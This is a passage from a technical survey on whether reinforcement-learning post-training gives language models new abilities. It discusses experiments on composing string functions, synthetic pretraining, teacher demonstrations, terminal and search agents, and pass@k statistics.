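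## Combining known skills: experiments with controlled prior knowledge

Researchers often can't settle whether RL taught a model anything new because they don't know what the model could do beforehand. Llama and Qwen models have learned from so much text that outsiders can't rule out that they had already seen a given strategy. Several research groups have avoided this problem by controlling what the model knows before RL. They either teach it each part of a task themselves or train it from scratch on generated data, and then test whether RL can teach it to combine the parts.

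### Invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_2 and func_14. To teach these functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they first showed the model each function's code and had it work out some outputs. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to recall what a function does from its name. Training a model on its own successful attempts in this way is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). The fine-tuned model was then the base model for RL.

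The RL problems nested one function inside another, and the model earned a reward only for the correct final string. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model therefore knew each function in the test problems but had never practised combining them.

One of their problems is to evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function, func_2, removes vowels, which leaves "htk". Next, func_14 doubles every letter to give "hhttkk". Finally, func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK".

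A model trained only with RFT applied one function, confused func_14 with func_10, and answered "hToEk". A model trained with RL on single functions left out the doubling and answered "hTk". After RL on pairs of functions, the model took a detour through the original string but then applied the functions in the right order and reached "hhttkk" before the last step.

The averages follow the same pattern:

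| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

More reliable execution of known steps could explain the Manufactoria results, but it can't easily explain these. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions only required getting each one right, a model with that accuracy should solve 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It fell far short of both. Part of the shortfall may come from unusual inputs, since in a nested problem one function receives strings that another has already altered. But most errors involved the nesting itself. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to classify answers to the three-function problems. Without RL on pairs, the models ignored the nesting in more than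 half of their answers and misread its structure in over a third. After RL on pairs, they never ignored it, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes on a single function.

The gains extended to problems deeper than any in training. On problems with four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. On problems with five, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the gap narrowed with more attempts. In this experiment, the gap narrowed on problems with one or two functions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve hide this kind of learning.

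However, the base model already solved about 5% of the three-function problems. Some of these successes may have been luck, because a function can leave its input unchanged. For example, func_16 collapses repeated letters, so a model that ignores it still gives the right output for "abc". In other cases the model probably did combine the functions, and RL could reinforce those successes.

### What carries over to another task

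Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. None of the models had RL on Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of both Countdown and the string functions through fine-tuning solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Adding RL on single string functions raised this to around 20%, while adding RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had the same RL but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

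It is less clear what the string practice taught. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. RL on pairs may have taught the model to keep going until it had used every element of a problem. That habit would also help in Countdown, but it falls short of a general ability to combine skills.

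### Models trained from scratch

Llama had probably also seen nested functions in ordinary code before it was taught func_2. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on ten billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem involves quantities that depend on one another in a known way, such as the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so lucky answers don't inflate the scores at large k.

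Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on four ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128. On the problems that pretraining had covered, RL improved accuracy with one attempt but never pass@128, whichever range it used. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 was close to zero. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard brought no such gains.

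Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence" and argue that it reconciles the two sides of the dispute. In their explanation, pretraining covers standard mathematics and code so well that RL can only make success more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found, while synthetic puzzles leave more to learn. This also fits the all-fail argument, since some attempts at problems on the edge still succeed.

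A second experiment tested how much exposure to a setting the model needs in pretraining before RL can extend its reasoning there. During pretraining, the model learned problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, but in another, such as schools instead of zoos, it saw only two-operation problems, and few or none of those. RL then used problems of every length from both settings. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, RL failed to transfer the model's long reasoning to that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues describe this exposure as sparse, but 1% of the ten billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million.

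They conclude that RL acts as a "compositor" that can build complex solutions from simple parts but needs pretraining to provide those parts. With the same total compute, more pretraining-style practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, followed by RL, did better on the hardest problems than RL alone.

### Shortcuts that pretraining never showed

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task that required a kind of step the model had never seen. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the original rules one by one would have exceeded this limit.

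RL led the model to combine rules. For example, it began to replace "bae" directly with "a", which merges the two rules above. It also learned to apply independent rules at different places in the string at once. These shortcuts became common only after thousands of training iterations, and the model reused many of them on later problems. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the RL-trained model solved such problems within 16 attempts.

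RFT on the same problems improved faster at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace this to what each method does with failed attempts. Suppose n of the G attempts in a GRPO group succeed, and some feature, such as a particular rewrite, appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages shows that the net push towards that feature is proportional to

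$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. If an invalid rewrite appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, the result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. RFT throws the failures away and imitates all four successes, including the two with the invalid rewrite. The RFT model did produce many more invalid rewrites. This may also explain why RFT did so badly on Yuan and colleagues' string problems.

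Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining examples shortened a string several times in a row, and found that RL reliably produced shortcuts only when these runs were common enough. Adding more shortening steps that weren't consecutive didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, on simplifying logic circuits. After fine-tuning had taught it to remove one gate at a time, it rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which no training problem had required. But Qwen3 probably knew some Boolean algebra from pretraining. The researchers disguised the gates with unfamiliar symbols, much as Yuan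 and colleagues disguised their functions, but neither disguise can remove a general habit of simplifying expressions or nesting functions.

### When the parts don't combine

Other experiments narrow Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but the models mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own training run on single functions failed in the same way. However, the model in DELTA's bouncing-ball experiment did combine skills it had practised separately.

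In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Again, RL on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while RL on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task. Even RL on sequences helped only modestly when a task required a skill the model lacked, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the component skills must come from elsewhere.

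He and colleagues explain the first result with a bound. If a model errs on a fraction ε of single operations, its chance of failing a sequence of T operations satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon,$$

where $C_T$ measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise within a sequence. At best $C_T$ equals T, so a 2% error rate allows up to 40% failures over 20 operations. When some situations never occur in single-operation training, such as having to merge results from two branches, even perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing.

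*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample. Its model already had the separate skills for a type of algebra problem, and RL trained it on chains of three to five such problems. RL worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains but otherwise brought no improvement, even though it rewarded combining the skills. Llama may have succeeded where this model failed because Llama's pretraining had included nested code. Yuan and colleagues also started RL with pairs, whereas chains of three to five parts may have been too hard for the model to solve any at first. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise finds that models must see individual skills used in combinations before they can recombine them in deeper ones.

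All these results come from small models, and the pretrained ones that Yuan, He, Abdulsalam and their colleagues used had at most 8 billion parameters. Pretraining has probably exposed larger models to many more combinations of skills, which could make RL better at extending those combinations but also leave fewer new ones to learn.

### Whether a combination is a new strategy

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, so a successful combination counts as new. Someone who thinks RL only reweights existing strategies can accept all their numbers and still argue that RL made familiar steps more likely to occur in a useful order.

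The two descriptions are compatible. As in the earlier ten-step example, a moderate gain at each step can make a very rare solution common. This counts as reweighting if a strategy is a single step, and as expansion if a strategy is a whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* described similar results as reweighting, while *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes them as expansion and argues that pure reweighting cannot explain all of RL's gains.

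Most of the interesting disagreement is about a level between these two, the general procedure. For nested functions, the procedure is to start with the innermost one and pass each result outwards. RL on single functions didn't produce this procedure, so learning it takes more than learning the functions. But the base model probably followed it occasionally, and RL failed to create it in models that had no experience of chaining steps. The evidence therefore supports the claim that RL can turn a rare and unreliable procedure into a general one that works on longer problems and with other functions, which is somewhat weaker than what Yuan and colleagues claim. None of these experiments shows RL inventing such a procedure from nothing. The shortcut from "bae" to "a" comes closest, since it never appeared as a step in pretraining, though one could also describe it as two known steps with the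 middle line left out.

### Agents as chains of short skills

An agent that processes an expense claim has to find the receipt, convert the currency, fill in the form and submit it. It may do each step well but still fail to enter the converted amount in the form. The experiments above suggest that RL on isolated tool calls would not fix this, and that training should include short sequences from the start. A study by He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on a tool-call benchmark. Training on requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several improved performance on both. This is only weak evidence about long tasks, because no call in that test depended on another's result and the calls could run in parallel.

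Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest training an agent on tasks it usually fails but sometimes completes, and replacing them as it improves. They also suggest that RL would struggle with software that pretraining barely covered. But an agent can read a manual during the task, whereas Yuan and colleagues hid the functions' definitions.

Even after successful training, models fail more often on longer tasks. The success rate of Yuan and colleagues' models fell from 64% on two functions to under 30% on three and about 15% on four. If each further function halved the success rate, a chain of ten would succeed about once in 400 attempts. Training on pairs can help an agent begin to solve longer tasks, but developers would probably have to keep lengthening the training tasks to make it dependable over dozens of steps.

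## Outside help: teacher traces and demonstrations before RL

If an agent never completes a task, outcome-based RL has no success to reinforce. Partial credit and easier tasks can produce the first successes, but many developers instead train the agent before RL to imitate successful attempts, often written by a stronger model. Imitation alone can widen the range of problems a model solves, as distillation did in mathematics. When RL follows, it is hard to tell whether the model's final abilities came from the teacher or from RL.

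### Worked solutions at the edge of a model's ability

Cai and colleagues designed a training method around the all-fail problem. They begin by sampling each training problem up to 256 times, under three random seeds, and recording when the first correct answer appears. The average over the seeds puts the problem in one of five bands:

| Band | Attempts needed for the first success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
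| Medium | 2 to 8 |
| Hard | more than 8, up to 32 |
| Frontier | more than 32, up to 256 |
| Beyond | no success within 256 |

A teacher model then writes solutions to a few problems near the limit of the model's ability. The method calls for the ten Frontier problems closest to the 32-attempt cutoff and the ten Beyond problems closest to the 256-attempt cutoff, though in practice the total ranged from 20 to 43. The teacher is instructed to justify its steps, include a check halfway through, give an alternative approach and finish with a review. The model learns to imitate these solutions in a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains with GRPO on a chosen range of bands. Cai and colleagues repeat this cycle three times, remeasuring the bands each time, so each model trains on 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

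The teacher only has to make the model succeed at a problem occasionally. If imitation raises the success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 15%, and RL can then raise the success rate further.

The choice of difficulty bands for GRPO balances hard problems against problems the model still sometimes solves. For Qwen2.5-7B, Cai and colleagues used everything above Easy in the first round, only Beyond in the second, and Frontier and Beyond in the third. For the instruction-tuned version, they widened the range instead, starting with Beyond alone and finishing with all five bands.

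The experiments compared the method with plain RLVR on five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Base model | Before training | Plain RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
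| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Plain RLVR's effect on individual benchmarks varied widely, from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4. On Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

Across the five models, 538 benchmark problems went unsolved in 256 attempts before training. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these and failed 38 that they had solved before. In Wu and colleagues' counts, by contrast, every RL-trained model lost more questions than it gained. One of the new counts is doubtful, because Cai and colleagues list 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but its benchmark scores imply 53. Without that model, the gains still outnumber the losses by 173 to 33.

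### What the teacher contributed

Cai and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so the 9.8 points can be attributed only to the method as a whole. They did not train on the teacher's solutions without RL, run the curriculum without a teacher, or give plain RLVR the same solutions first. They also don't name the teacher or report how many steps each RL run lasted.

Part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning, because some starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned from a much stronger model's reasoning, and Wen and colleagues trusted it to judge other models' solutions. Yet in Cai and colleagues' tests it solved only 10% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while guessing whole numbers at random would solve about 23%. A model can do worse than random guessing if it repeats the same wrong answers or runs out of room before it answers.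 The teacher had to put every final answer in a box, so imitating it may have taught some models to finish in a form the checker could read. Plain RLVR can teach that too, which might explain its large gains on Qwen3-8B.

Qwen2.5-7B didn't simply learn the answers from the teacher's solutions, either. Over three rounds, it saw solutions to 40 problems from the Beyond band. At the end, it could solve only 21 of the 61 training problems that were Beyond at the start, given 256 attempts at each.

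I think the result is good evidence that RL with a little guidance can widen the range of problems a model can solve. It isn't evidence that RL discovers solutions unaided, because the model had imitated another model's reasoning before each round of RL. Some Beyond problems may not have needed a teacher, since larger groups of attempts might have produced a success.

### A terminal agent with demonstrations

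The same question of credit comes up with agents that work in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active for any one token. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as building an old graphics program from its source code. A program checks the state of the machine at the end of each task.

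In one run, RL started from the original model, rewarded only complete success, and raised the score from 43.8% to 47.2%. SFT on demonstrations (complete examples of successful attempts) brought the original model to 49.4%. In another run, RL started from the SFT model and reached 64.0%.

Demonstrations were not the only difference between the two RL runs:

| | RL from the original model | RL after demonstrations |
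|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 14,601 from a public collection | 15,000 synthetic tasks, filtered for quality |
| Reward | 1 for complete success, otherwise 0 | Number of checks passed, divided by 20 |
| PPO's value network | Untrained at the start | Trained in advance |
| Routing replay | No | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% → 47.2% | 49.4% → 64.0% |

This kind of model passes each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Small numerical differences can make the training software pick different experts from those that produced the attempt, so routing replay forces it to use the same ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no run that isolates the effect of the reward.

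The reward may have mattered a great deal. When RL began on the synthetic tasks, complete successes were too rare to teach the model much, the same obstacle that partial credit overcame in Manufactoria. The new reward gave partial credit based on the number of checks passed, not the fraction, so passing ten of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing two of four on an easy one earns 0.1. Another run that started from demonstrations and used this reward, on 37,484 unfiltered tasks, reached 59.9%. No run with this reward started from the original model, so it is unknown how far partial credit would have gone without demonstrations.

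The algorithm also affected the score. GRPO scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps on the filtered tasks with the same partial-credit reward, while the PPO run scored 56.2% after 10 steps.

The gap between the first RL run and the demonstration-trained model is too small to mean much. Their scores correspond to 42 and 44 tasks, and Yang and colleagues report that repeated tests of a single model vary by about three. The rise to 57 tasks (64.0%) after demonstrations and RL is much larger than that, but it is somewhat overstated because they picked the best score among the checkpoints they tested on the benchmark itself.

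The models may also have had different turn limits. Yang and colleagues state that every model had at most 60 turns per task, but in their breakdown of the results, T1, the final model, averaged 94 turns and the demonstration-trained model averaged 32. Their case studies list limits of 500 turns for T1 and 100 for the demonstration-trained model. If the main scores also came from unequal limits, some of the gain attributed to RL came from allowing T1 more turns.

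### Dividing the credit

Yang and colleagues attribute 72% of the improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to RL, which added 14.6 of the 20.2 points. The split is much more even on their other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original model | After demonstrations | After demonstrations and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks solved) | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (tasks solved) | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
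| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (average reward) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Adding up points in this way assumes that each stage would have contributed the same amount without the other. If RL worked only because demonstrations had made some tasks solvable, both stages were necessary for the same points, so those points can't be split between them.

Demonstrations may have made some hard tasks solvable, while RL made success on medium tasks more reliable. On the medium tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, demonstrations raised the score from 56% to 58%, and RL then raised it to 78%. On the hard tasks, demonstrations raised it from 20% to 30%, and RL added only three points. But the benchmark has just 89 tasks, so the ten-point gain on the hard group represents a handful of them.

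These are all single-attempt scores, and Yang and colleagues report no pass@k results that would show whether the agent solved new tasks or only became more consistent.

Yang and colleagues do compare individual attempts. One task was to build the graphics program POV-Ray 2.2, but the usual download site no longer had the file. The demonstration-trained model wrote that it should look for another source, but it kept trying sources that returned web pages instead of the file, until the pages overflowed its context window. T1 drew the same conclusion, found a working mirror and finished the task. In another task, both models wrote a correct program, but only T1 deleted a leftover file that the checker did not allow. Yang and colleagues conclude that RL changed what the model does with conclusions it could already reach. Two chosen examples can't establish that for the whole benchmark, but they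 look more like greater reliability than new technique.

The demonstrations may not have come from a teacher. Yang and colleagues describe the demonstration stage as "rejection-sampling-style fine-tuning" and don't say which model produced the examples. If the original model wrote them, the stage was closer to the rejection fine-tuning in Yuan and colleagues' experiments than to distillation, and outside reasoning contributed nothing to the 49.4%.

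### Recorded actions as hints

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*. They trained models to answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. Their method, ActGuide-RL, gives the agent hints during RL instead of training it on complete demonstrations beforehand.

The hints are lists of actions, such as search queries and pages to open, without the reasoning behind them. Ji and colleagues present the method as a way of using the records people leave when they operate computers, but in the experiments the actions came from successful runs by Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, a larger search agent, so the help again came from a stronger model.

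For each question, the agent first makes eight attempts without a hint. If any succeeds, training proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the method adds the first few recorded actions to the prompt as a suggested plan and lets the agent try again. A binary search finds the shortest hint that produces a success. With eight recorded actions, for instance, it might try the first four, then the first two if the agent succeeded or the first six if it failed.

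The finished agent will have no hints, so training has to transfer what it did with them to the unhinted prompt. For each token of a hinted attempt, ActGuide-RL computes the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token} \mid \text{history and hint})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being updated. The ratio scales the update. If the agent chose a search term with probability 0.5 when it had the hint but would have chosen it with probability 0.05 otherwise, r starts at 0.1. A success then reinforces that choice only a tenth as strongly as it would in an ordinary attempt. The agent therefore learns slowly from exactly those steps that depended most on the hint, which is a good reason to keep hints short.

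Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each combination of training stages. The SFT stage used 4,000 complete successful trajectories from the same larger agent. All RL runs used the same 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the SFT data. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly on four search benchmarks.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
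|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| RL | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| SFT | 35.0 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| SFT, then ActGuide-RL | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Hints raised RL scores by 5 to 28 points. ActGuide-RL roughly matched or beat SFT followed by RL on every benchmark except BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult questions about the Chinese web. It beat plain RL on average for all four starting models Ji and colleagues tested, although the margins were mostly smaller than with Qwen3-4B.

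Imitating complete demonstrations hurt the model's performance outside search. After SFT, it scored 29.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.5% after plain RL and 36.9% after ActGuide-RL. SFT also made the model worse at following instructions.

When Ji and colleagues gave hints without first waiting for eight failures, the GAIA score fell from 35.9% to 24.3%, slightly below plain RL. It fell to 22.3% when they removed the method for transferring hinted attempts to the unhinted model. Adding 10% irrelevant actions to the recordings did little harm, but adding 20% cut the score to 29.1%, so noise could also be a problem with real human data.

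### Whether the hints reached new territory

Ji and colleagues argue that the failed questions are beyond the model's reach and that more attempts wouldn't help because the obstacle is structural. Eight failures are weak evidence for that, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a question would fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. The model could probably already solve many of the questions that triggered a hint, though only occasionally.

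Ji and colleagues have some evidence from larger samples, but it concerns the model before training. They interrupted attempts at various points while the agent was following the recorded actions, removed the hint and sampled 32 continuations from each point. On harder questions, some continuations succeeded, but only from points past a certain stage. The agent could finish these questions once helped past a difficult stretch, so it lacked only a particular part of the solution. Ji and colleagues did not measure pass@k for the trained agents, so this doesn't show whether training widened what those agents could solve.

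Another of their experiments suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on reaching new situations. In this version the agent made every attempt without a hint. Training then shifted its probability for each token towards the one it would have assigned with the hint in view, so the agent learned from the teacher's choices in situations it had reached by itself. It scored 36.9% on GAIA, 30.3% on WebWalkerQA and 26.0% on XBench. Its gain over plain RL was about two-thirds of ActGuide-RL's on WebWalkerQA and slightly larger than ActGuide-RL's on GAIA. Hinted attempts added most on XBench, where they accounted for 11 points of ActGuide-RL's 19-point advantage.

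### How much depends on the starting point

With the same RL questions, Ji and colleagues' agent averaged 18% over the four benchmarks when RL started from the original model and 28% when it started after SFT. The higher score came from SFT rather than from larger gains during RL, which raised the original model's average by seven points but lowered the SFT model's by one, mostly because of XBench.

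Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which RL added most of its points after demonstrations. The difference may come from the amount of training. The search agent made only about one pass through 2,000 questions, whereas the terminal agent's main run learned from about 56,000 attempts and had partial credit. Demonstrations can therefore raise an agent's final ability but leave RL little to add, or they can enable the agent to solve new tasks, which a long RL run then teaches it to solve reliably.

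If an agent almost never succeeds at the start of RL, a few dozen solutions to well-chosen tasks might change the outcome more than thousands of further training steps would, so a stalled run may not show the limits of agent RL. Demonstrations also change the model that RL starts from, so anyone who compares the original model with the finished agent will credit RL with whatever the demonstrations taught. To find out what RL added, a developer would have to sample the demonstration-trained model many times on the same tasks, with the same limit on turns, before RL begins.

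## A search agent: varying attempts and turns together

The terminal and search agents described above were scored on single attempts, which can't show whether RL widened the range of tasks they could solve. Zhai and colleagues gave a search agent 64 attempts at each question, before and after RL training, and also varied how many searches it could make per attempt. They conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on questions where one search has to build on another. On these questions, the RL agent's advantage over its base model grew with the number of attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that RL's advantage shrank with more attempts in mathematics. Even with 64 attempts, though, the RL search agent solved only four more questions in a hundred than its base model.

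### Why the number of searches matters

In this experiment, pass@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T searches. Zhai and colleagues ran a separate set of 64 attempts for each limit and applied the usual pass@k estimator to each set. When T is 0, the agent must answer without searching, and the measure is ordinary pass@k.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the questions used in this experiment, gives the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" As with the earlier question about a film's director, an agent that doesn't know the name needs one search to find it and another to find the birth date. If a question strictly required both searches, attempts limited to one search would all fail, however many there were. If allowing two searches raised the success rate of each attempt to 30%, at least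 one of four attempts would succeed 76% of the time.

### Three agents and 300 problems

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already tuned to follow instructions. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT, using the same 200 HotpotQA questions. In both cases they trained a small set of about 40 million added parameters and left the original ones fixed.

The RL agent made eight attempts at a question, with up to five searches in each. It earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the stored one, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise. The SFT agent imitated one demonstration per question, which the researchers built from a template. For a chained question, the steps were to search for the title of the first relevant paragraph, name the person or thing linking it to the second, search for the second title and give the answer.

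The test had 100 problems of each of three types:

- Chained questions, like the one about Radiohead's singer, where the second search depends on the first. HotpotQA calls these bridge questions.
- Comparison questions, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The agent can write both searches from the question alone.
- Mathematics problems from MATH500, with no search tool. Neither trained agent had practised mathematics, so this was a control.

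Each HotpotQA question came with its own ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Two contained the facts needed for the answer, and the other eight were distractors. A search returned the one paragraph whose words best matched the query.

The table shows the share of problems solved within a given number of attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the HotpotQA questions.

| Problems | Agent | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
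|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Chained | RL | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Chained | SFT | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
| Comparison | Base | 18.6% | 43.4% | 69.0% | 82% |
| Comparison | RL | 27.8% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 86% |
| Comparison | SFT | 39.8% | 67.9% | 80.8% | 85% |
| Mathematics | Base | 42.5% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 84% |
| Mathematics | RL | 43.3% | 65.4% | 76.8% | 84% |
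| Mathematics | SFT | 42.7% | 65.5% | 77.4% | 89% |

On chained questions, the RL agent started slightly behind the base model, passed it at about four attempts and was four points ahead at 64. It solved five questions that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as the agent trading a little reliability for the ability to solve more questions.

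On comparison questions, RL led by 17 points at four attempts, but the lead then shrank to four points, roughly as we would expect from reweighting. In mathematics, the RL agent gained three problems and lost three.

Zhai and colleagues call the expansion "substantial" on chained questions and "small" on comparison questions, but RL gained five questions and lost one on each type. The difference is that RL's lead was largest at 64 attempts only on the chained questions.

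### How much five to one can prove

If training had made gains and losses equally likely, each question that only one of the two agents solved would be like a coin toss. The exact test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* uses this idea. Six tosses produce a split of five to one or more extreme, in either direction, with probability

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 6}{2^6} \approx 0.22.$$

Such a split would therefore occur by chance about one time in five. A less conservative test gives a probability of 0.125. Combining the two types of search question gives ten gains and two losses, with a probability of about 0.04. The combined result is better evidence that RL expanded what the agent could solve in 64 attempts, but it does not support the claim that the expansion was specific to chained questions.

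In the mathematics control, the SFT agent gained five problems and lost none, although it was trained only on search questions. Either this happened by chance, or the training helped in some way unrelated to the skill it was meant to teach. Either explanation could also account for RL's five-to-one split.

The result also depends on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 steps, the RL agent solved 78 chained questions, only one more than the base model. It solved 81 at the end, though its average reward during training showed no upward trend over those last 150 steps. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the late updates were still widening the agent's range, but the count could easily vary by three questions between checkpoints. A variant with an extra reward for finding new combinations of paragraphs also solved 78 after 700 steps, including four that the base model missed, but it missed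 three that the base model solved.

Zhai and colleagues checked for sampling error by using each agent's observed success rate on each question to simulate 64 new attempts, a thousand times over. On chained questions, the 95% interval was two to eight for gains and one to five for losses. They note that these intervals are well away from zero, but resampling two identical agents would also produce some gains and losses, so this doesn't show an expansion.

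The simulation also treats a question with no successes as impossible, so it can lower an agent's count of solved questions but never raise it. The RL agent solved an average of 77.2 chained questions in the simulations, compared with 81 in the real test. Losing about four would take roughly ten questions that the agent had solved only once in 64 attempts, so its lead depends partly on rare successes.

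The base model's failures are also inconclusive, since 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%. Zhai and colleagues describe the five newly solved questions as outside the base model's abilities "at any sampling budget", but 64 attempts can't establish that. The base model was still solving about five more questions each time the number of attempts doubled. With 128 attempts, it might have matched the RL agent's score at 64, although the RL agent would probably have improved too.

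### A lead without a second search

If RL taught the agent to connect searches, the agent should gain an advantage once it can search twice. The table shows how many of the 100 chained questions each agent solved within 64 attempts.

| Searches allowed per attempt | Base | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

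The RL agent was already four questions ahead when each agent could search only once. Allowing a second search added nine correct answers to each agent's total, and further searches added little. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that RL did not teach the agent to make longer chains of searches. They argue that it learned to get more correct answers from two-search chains, but that doesn't explain its lead with one search. The RL agent may be ahead on different questions at different search limits, so the totals can't rule out some improvement in chaining.

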